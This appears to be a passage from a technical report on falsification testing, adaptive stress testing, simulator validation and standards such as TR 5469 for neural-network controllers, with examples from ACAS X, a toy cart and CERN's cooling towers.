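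The table compares random testing with two directed programs. FReaK, which competed in 2025, fits a simple linear model to the simulations, calculates reachable sets for that model and then tests the most dangerous inputs on the real simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own program uses a language model (GPT-5 mini, well behind the best models of 2026) to propose each input. To save money, they limited it to 100 simulations per run. Each cell gives the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations those runs needed.

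| Specification | Random testing | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles near each new target | 10 runs, 38.6 | 10 runs, 2.0 | 1 run, 97 |
| The same, with a wider permitted error | none | 10 runs, 30.9 | none |
| Magnet reaches set positions at set times | none | 10 runs, 192.3 | 10 runs, 1.0 |
| Condenser pressure stays in range | none | 10 runs, 45.1 | none |

The language model did better on conventional systems, and it had the best or joint-best result on 14 of all 21 specifications in the study. Much of this success came from using the meanings of words in the prompt. For the car that must not exceed a speed of 120, a smaller model needed an average of 25 simulations when the prompt only numbered the inputs, but 1.4 when it named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement. Information about what a throttle does probably helps little in guessing where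 a trained network has a flaw.

Directed search does not always outperform random testing. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give results from four directed programs for the first magnet specification. One succeeded in only three of ten runs. The other three always succeeded but averaged between 73 and 367 simulations, compared with about 39 for random testing. When the rules limited the target to three constant values in turn, random testing needed 277 simulations and all five directed programs needed fewer. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, because each program had strengths and weaknesses and some needed separate tuning for each test.

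### Searches that find nothing

A search that finds no failure proves little about whether a controller is safe. In 2025, FReaK found failures in the condenser system in all ten of its runs. Ten runs of random testing, with 1,500 simulations each, found none. In 2026, none of the directed programs that reported a result found one either, although the test system had not changed.

The random tests supported a weaker claim. By the usual formula, 15,000 runs without a failure give 99% confidence that fewer than about one in 3,000 runs would fail, if inputs in use are distributed as they were in the tests. A controller with a fault can still meet that bound. A directed search can't support this kind of claim, because its inputs are not a random sample of the inputs the machine will receive in use.

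One program, Part-X, does try to estimate what fraction of the input range leads to failure. It fits a statistical model to the margins it has measured and reports a 95% confidence interval. For the condenser, with inputs free to vary in any way, the upper end of the interval was zero. Part-X may have searched a narrower family of inputs than FReaK, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. But these intervals are a weak basis for a safety claim, because the upper end was also zero for a specification about the gaps between five cars, even though Part-X had found failures in nine of its ten runs.

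A better search program may also find failures that an older one missed. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the search program FReaK could not make an F-16 ground-collision avoidance system fail in the 2024 competition. In 2025 it succeeded on the first simulation in every run.

An engineer can narrow the search by proving part of the range safe. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachability analysis to discard groups of behaviours that cannot violate the specification, then searches only the rest. This made finding failures up to 98% faster. The controllers were conventional programs, and the neural network modelled the plant. The same approach would suit a neural-network controller, such as the ACAS Xu networks, for which reachability analysis proved 90.3% of starts safe and left the rest undecided.

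### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification program may return a failure that would almost never happen, such as two pilots making a long series of bizarre manoeuvres. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead. It scores a simulated encounter by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of all its random events. It then adds a bonus if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, or subtracts the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not. A collision reached through three events with a probability of 0.1 each therefore scores higher than one reached through a single event with a probability of 0.00001.

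*Adaptive Stress Testing* applies this method to a prototype of ACAS X. The prototype looks up its advice in a table, but the method treats the controller as a black box, so it would work the same way on a neural network. At each step, the search program chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator, which determines what the pilots do next. It builds a tree of these choices and spends more time on branches with high scores, while still trying new ones. Replaying the seeds reproduces the encounter exactly.

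The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one typical case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed the advice to climb, which had become wrong. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 situations. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

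The 18% figure comes from starting situations that were likely to lead to a collision and a search that made the pilots behave as badly as it could, so it does not measure collision risk. Most of the two-aircraft cases the search found were extremely improbable. The researchers also acknowledge that when a search found no collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

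A variation of the method compares two systems by running both in parallel and searching for encounters in which one fails and the other does not. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in all. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these paths, and TCAS alone in 39. The numbers are small, but they agree with ordinary simulations in which ACAS X was the safer system. These results were part of the evidence for accepting ACAS X as a standard in 2018.

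### Checking the simulator

An engineer who replays a simulated failure and gets the same result has proved that the model violates its specification, but the real machine may not violate it. When the competition organisers reran the inputs that participants submitted, some reported failures did not recur. One program had checked the signals only at separate instants, and in other cases the participants' and organisers' computers were configured differently. In the ACAS X study, some simulated collisions began with one aircraft suddenly accelerating towards another. The simulator left out the real system's warnings about nearby traffic, which pilots receive well before they are told to climb or descend and which make such manoeuvres less likely.

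Details missing from a simulator can also hide failures. Suppose the fault-free cart's electronics are slow, so that each command is based on a position measured three steps earlier. A simulator without this delay shows the cart settling in the middle. The real cart, starting at rest at 1, overshoots to -1.25, swings back to 1.5 and then out to about -1.78. At the 26th step it reaches 2.09 and is off the track. More tests in the same simulator would not reveal this failure.

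Subclause 9.4 of TR 5469 accepts simulation as an effective way to test AI systems, partly because it allows tests that would be dangerous or too expensive in reality. Engineers can also inject faults, for example by altering single weights to imitate damaged memory. But the report expects them to examine the simulator itself first, on four points:

- Fitness for purpose: the simulator should model the conditions that matter for the test. If the machine never works at night, nobody has to check the camera model in poor light.
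- Capability: its assumptions and level of detail should be good enough to reveal the faults in question, with a stated tolerance for differences from reality.
- Correctness: the code and calculations should be right, and engineers should know how sensitive the results are to small changes.
- Accuracy: the simulator should reproduce measurements from the real world. For a vehicle, engineers can check this for the separate models first, then for the chassis and the sensors in their surroundings, and finally for everything together.

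TR 5469 also recommends running the same scenarios at several levels: on a model of the controller, on its actual software, and on the actual hardware connected to a simulated plant. The hardware tests should expose the cart's slow electronics. Physical tests show whether the simulator's results match reality, and they include effects that nobody thought to simulate, but cost and time limit how many can be run. For a neural-network controller, it is not enough for the simulator to match reality on average, because a simulated sensor that is wrong by 0.005, though accurate enough for most purposes, could move the cart's reading on or off the spike.

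ACAS X again provides some evidence of how large the gap can be. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes two series of test flights in which pilots flew 279 scripted encounters. The developers used the data to correct and validate their simulator, and found several performance problems in the system. Nine months of airline-style operation across the United States later showed that the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft still needed changes. The scripted flights kept the aircraft well apart for safety, so the developers could use them to check the simulator in ordinary encounters, but not in the last seconds before a collision, when most of the simulated failures occurred.

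## What standards bodies and regulators accept as evidence

Tests and proofs help get a machine into service only if an assessor accepts them, and assessors work from official documents. The most general one on AI and functional safety is TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has reissued. It contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts still take such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be.

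Under subclause 9.5 of TR 5469, when no absolute proof is possible for a function, developers should derive an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system and justify it. For a neural-network controller, this again runs into the problem that the operational profile is unknown. The document's more practical advice concerns the equipment around the network, on the principle that a failure-tolerant architecture is better than improvements to the AI alone.

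### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knows of such methods for Class III. One controller can contain technology from several classes. The code library that multiplies the weights is ordinary software and belongs in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

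A second scale describes what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the cart on its short track:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | in a safety-related system, able to make automatic decisions | the network steers the cart and nothing checks its commands |
| A2 | in a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | a network reports wear in the emergency brake |
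| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | an AI tool writes the code for the emergency brake |
| B2 | used only in development, for a function that cannot | an AI tool writes the code for a warning display |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | the network steers while separate equipment guards the edge |
| D | outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | a network on an isolated computer plans the cart's timetable |

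At Levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs extra requirements chosen for the application, and Class III technology has no accepted route. At Level D, existing standards apply whatever the class. Developers can therefore make a network easier to accept by giving it less responsibility.

The boundary between Classes II and III is vague. A small controller that a verifier can analyse completely seems a clear case of Class II. But an example in Annex B also puts a network that finds pedestrians in camera images in Class II, because methods exist for each property it should have. The methods for specifying the data set are manual curation and active learning, in which the training program picks the examples for people to label next. Both can improve a data set, but neither shows how often the network will miss a pedestrian. An assessor who knows only that a network is in Class II therefore knows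 little about the strength of the evidence.

### Which conventional techniques carry over

Annex A goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the main functional safety standard. It formally covers only Class I elements, but many of its comments distinguish between the supporting code and the trained model:

| Technique | Comment in Annex A |
|---|---|
| Black-box testing and simulation | applicable |
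| Probabilistic testing | applicable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Fault trees | applicable, but should also cover how developers prepared the data |
| Coding standards | applicable to libraries, very difficult for models |
| Running every line and branch in tests | applicable to the code, but less informative than usual |
| Limits on module size | should count nodes, layers or connections instead of lines |
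| Formal verification | possible to some extent, "hardly possible for the whole AI system" |

If anything, the comment on running every line understates the problem. A single test can execute every line of a program for the cart's network, so full code coverage would provide no evidence about the spike in the faulty network's commands.

Annex A's comment on formal verification needs updating for small controllers. It attributes the difficulty to the size of the executable code, but a neural network's code is short. The difficulty comes from the number of undecided ReLUs, and current verifiers can handle networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. The comment is still fair for a whole system that includes cameras.

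### Moving the burden of proof to a supervisor

Subclause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes arrangements in which safety does not depend on the network alone. A conventional backup controller can take over when a monitor detects trouble. It may be less efficient than the network as long as it is safe, and it may do no more than switch off the power. A supervisor can also restrict the network to safe commands. For the cart, the two can work together as follows:

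1. The supervisor adds the network's command to the cart's position.
2. If the result is within 2 of the middle, it passes the command to the motor.
3. Otherwise it sends the command -0.5x.

A command that passes the check leaves the cart on the track, and the substitute command halves the cart's distance from the middle. The cart is therefore safe with any network. At x = 0.705, the supervisor rejects the faulty network's command, which would take the cart to 3.3525, and sends -0.3525 instead. The proof does not involve the network's weights, so it is equally short for a network of any size.

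The supervisor also resolves the blank entry in the cart's fault tree. A wrong command now causes harm only if the supervisor fails too, so the two events go under an AND gate. An analyst who has no probability for the wrong command can set it to 1. If the supervisor's hardware has 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, this branch contributes at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, whatever the network does.

That figure depends on the accuracy of the supervisor's model of the plant. Suppose someone fits a motor that moves the cart five times as far as commanded. From a start of 1, even the fault-free network's command of -0.5 takes the cart to -1.5, although the model predicted 0.5. The next command is 0.75. The supervisor approves this command because the model predicts a position of -0.75, but the cart lands at 2.25, off the track.

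For a machine with momentum, the supervisor has to check that the machine can still stop in time after each command. If it checked only the next position, it would intervene too late. Suppose the cart moves by its current speed at each step, and braking can reduce that speed by only 0.1 per step. From position 1 at a speed of 0.5, full braking takes the cart to 1.5, then 1.9, then 2.2, and it needs a total distance of 1.5 to stop. For this reason, TR 5469 advises against simple output limits for such systems and suggests barrier functions.

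A shared sensor is another weakness. If the position reading is wrong by up to 0.1, the supervisor can allow for this by stopping the cart at 1.9 instead of 2. But if the sensor sticks at one value, the network and the supervisor act on the same false reading, so the AND gate no longer describes two separate failures.

The limits can also be too tight. A supervisor that accepted only commands within 0.01 of -0.5x would block dangerous commands, but the network would contribute almost nothing. TR 5469 warns of this outcome, in which the network merely mimics the limiter.

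Some tasks have no simple check. In another example in Annex B, a warehouse robot must stop before it hits anything. A neural network converts camera images into distances, and conventional code stops the motor if something is too close. This code is easy to verify, but it relies on the network's distances, so the network still has to be verified.

### Voting and statistical evaluation

A system can also take a vote among several networks. If three networks control the cart and the system uses the middle of their three commands, a spike in one network does no harm. Identical copies would all have the same spike, so TR 5469 recommends diversity, for example in development teams, training data, sensors and hardware. It also suggests using simulation to show that the networks have no failures in common. This is weak evidence, because if the training data and the simulations both lack starts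 between 0.702 and 0.708, all the networks could misbehave there without the simulations revealing it.

Developers can also evaluate the network statistically. According to TR 5469, this gives a confidence interval for the error under a given distribution of inputs, but no hard upper limit. TR 5469 suggests including more of the rare events that would do the most harm. This helps to find faults, but the failure rate in the test is then no longer the rate in use. To estimate that rate, engineers have to weight the results as in importance sampling, which requires knowing how often the rare events occur in use.

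### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes AI in a way that does not fit adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts or issues a machine's commands. In this description, an AI system consists of a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and produces a result such as a prediction. The algorithm depends little on the application's purpose, so engineers can usually treat it as ordinary software under IEC 61508.

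In a control loop, by contrast, sensors feed a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the controller receives a fixed set of information from this model and sends commands to the actuators. If the controller is the "algorithm", the supposedly ordinary part contains the neural network and all the system's information about its goals. Ladkin concludes that electrotechnical standards do not adequately cover adaptive controllers. The argument applies both to networks that learn in flight and to those fully trained beforehand.

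Part of this disagreement is about words. For a frozen controller, one can call the weights the model and the code that multiplies them the algorithm. The description then fits the cart quite well, with a command as the result instead of a prediction. Ladkin acknowledges that TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example, but complains that it defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published text does define "AI model", but so broadly that it covers almost any representation of a system, and it does not define "algorithm".

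The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because an assessor who judges a network by its outputs for separate inputs will miss failures that develop over several steps, such as the faulty cart's failure when it starts at 1.41. The advice on supervisors in TR 5469 covers systems that change over time, but the model-and-algorithm picture does not include the control loop. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a successor, TS 22440, which is to contain requirements. IEC is also reviewing what IEC 61508-3 specifies about AI.

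### Nuclear power

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI into four categories by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. Control and protection algorithms can fall into the most demanding category, where people may not have time to check an output before it takes effect. Either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to handle its failures. The regulators prefer the simplest technology that can do the job.

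The conventional limits they suggest for the AI's outputs can have odd effects in a closed loop. Suppose conventional equipment restricts the faulty cart's commands to [-0.5, 0.5]. From 0.705 the cart moves to 1.205, where the network correctly commands a move back of 0.6025, but the limit allows only 0.5. The cart returns to exactly 0.705, so it stays on the track but repeats this cycle forever.

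The three regulators accept that future techniques may verify AI well enough for uses where a failure would be serious, but someone would first have to demonstrate those techniques clearly. If one regulator accepts a system, the other two may still want to assess it themselves.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) is also non-binding. It is meant to inform member states' own plans, and its recommendations are expert opinions that do not represent a consensus of the members.

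In its March 2026 report for the British regulator, Adelard describes in more detail what a developer could argue. The easiest claim is that no output of the AI can cause harm, for instance because a valve physically cannot open too far. But the same would be true of a random number generator, so the developer also has to show that the AI is better than conventional equipment. A second claim is that other equipment or people will prevent the harm. Failing that, the developer can argue that the AI removes larger risks than it creates, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the usual British test.

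Adelard describes three kinds of monitor that can support the claim that other equipment prevents harm. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range the system was designed for. It would accept the faulty cart's start at 0.705, which is well inside [-1, 1]. A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the network, but Adelard warns against treating the network's confidence values as probabilities. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs, as the cart's supervisor does, and is the only one of the three that would reliably catch the spike.

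Adelard doubts that a conventional backup will often be available, since developers mostly use AI where conventional software cannot do the job. But a controller's backup only has to bring the machine to a safe state, which a simple rule such as -0.5x can often do, even if it wastes energy or time.

British nuclear policy expects evidence of excellent development practice and an independent assessment of the result for any computer-based system. According to Adelard, AI models are often so complex that an independent assessor can only do black-box testing on the trained model. This is too pessimistic for small controllers, because the assessor can run a second verifier on the frozen network. Adelard concludes overall that developers cannot yet show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology, so the safety case has to rest on the system around those components.

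### Road vehicles and aircraft

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). Fink and colleagues list it with TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 24029 among the few documents on machine learning in safety-critical systems, and say all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. This is too strong for TR 5469, given the cautious comments in its Annex A. TR 5469's car example relies instead on an architecture in which one layer perceives the surroundings, plans and steers, and a separate protection layer can stop the car.

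The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its non-binding concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, with guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, formed a joint working group on machine learning in 2019. The closest precedent may be the acceptance of ACAS X, which rested partly on the simulations and searches described in the previous section. But engineers can inspect its table of advice entry by entry, which they cannot do with a neural network.

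### The cooling towers at CERN

CERN has tried formal verification on a controller for the cooling towers that serve the Large Hadron Collider, its main particle accelerator. The controller chooses a fan speed and one of three modes: ventilation with the fan on, showering with the fan off, or bypass. Model predictive control can do this efficiently, but it needs a lot of memory and computing power for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial plants. Engineers therefore trained a small neural network to imitate it. The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight units.

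Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, set out six questions about this network:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can the network select each of the three modes? | a mode it can never select suggests a design error |
| Can it command fan speeds in each of four ranges? | the same |
| In ventilation mode, can the fan speed leave the range from 60 to 100%? | the network would be breaking an operating rule |
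| If all temperatures rise in ventilation mode, can the mode change? | hotter water should not stop the ventilation |
| Can a mode's score become negative? | this would reveal a numerical overflow |
| Can a slight change in the inputs change the mode? | the answers show engineers where the modes meet |

The engineers compared four approaches: ordinary testing, the SMT solver Z3, the neural-network verifier nnenum, and PLCverif, CERN's own tool for checking PLC programs. PLCverif analyses the code that runs on the plant, so it can also find errors made in translating the network into PLC code. To use nnenum, the engineers had to remove the network's last layer and split the network in two, one part for the mode and one for the fan speed, so they could no longer check requirements that involve both. Two other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, did not work because of compatibility and reproducibility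 problems.

The PLC version accepts temperatures to one decimal place, so there are only 51 possible readings between 20 and 25 degrees. If all three temperatures had a range of that size, there would be 132,651 combinations, few enough to run every one. For larger networks, Fink and colleagues report from experience that checking the program code is not suitable, because there are too many states and floating-point arithmetic takes too much computation.

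The study also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. In the code that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print, the assertion about fan speed in ventilation mode lacks the "NOT" that the others have, so it requires the fault it should exclude. It also gives the speed as a fraction, while the assertions about speed ranges use percentages. These may be misprints, but a sound verifier checks the specification it is given, even if that specification is wrong, so someone has to review the specification as carefully as the proof.

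None of the six questions concerns the water temperature over time, which the towers are meant to control. Proving how the temperature behaves would require a model of the towers and either a reachability analysis or a certificate. The network was also only a preliminary version, and Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) stress in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* that CERN had not deployed it.

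No regulator appears to have publicly accepted a formal proof as the main evidence for a neural-network controller in service. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks for safety functions, so an assessor would have no criteria for judging one in that role, even with a complete proof. CERN could still use a network for everyday cooling if conventional equipment enforced the temperature limits.
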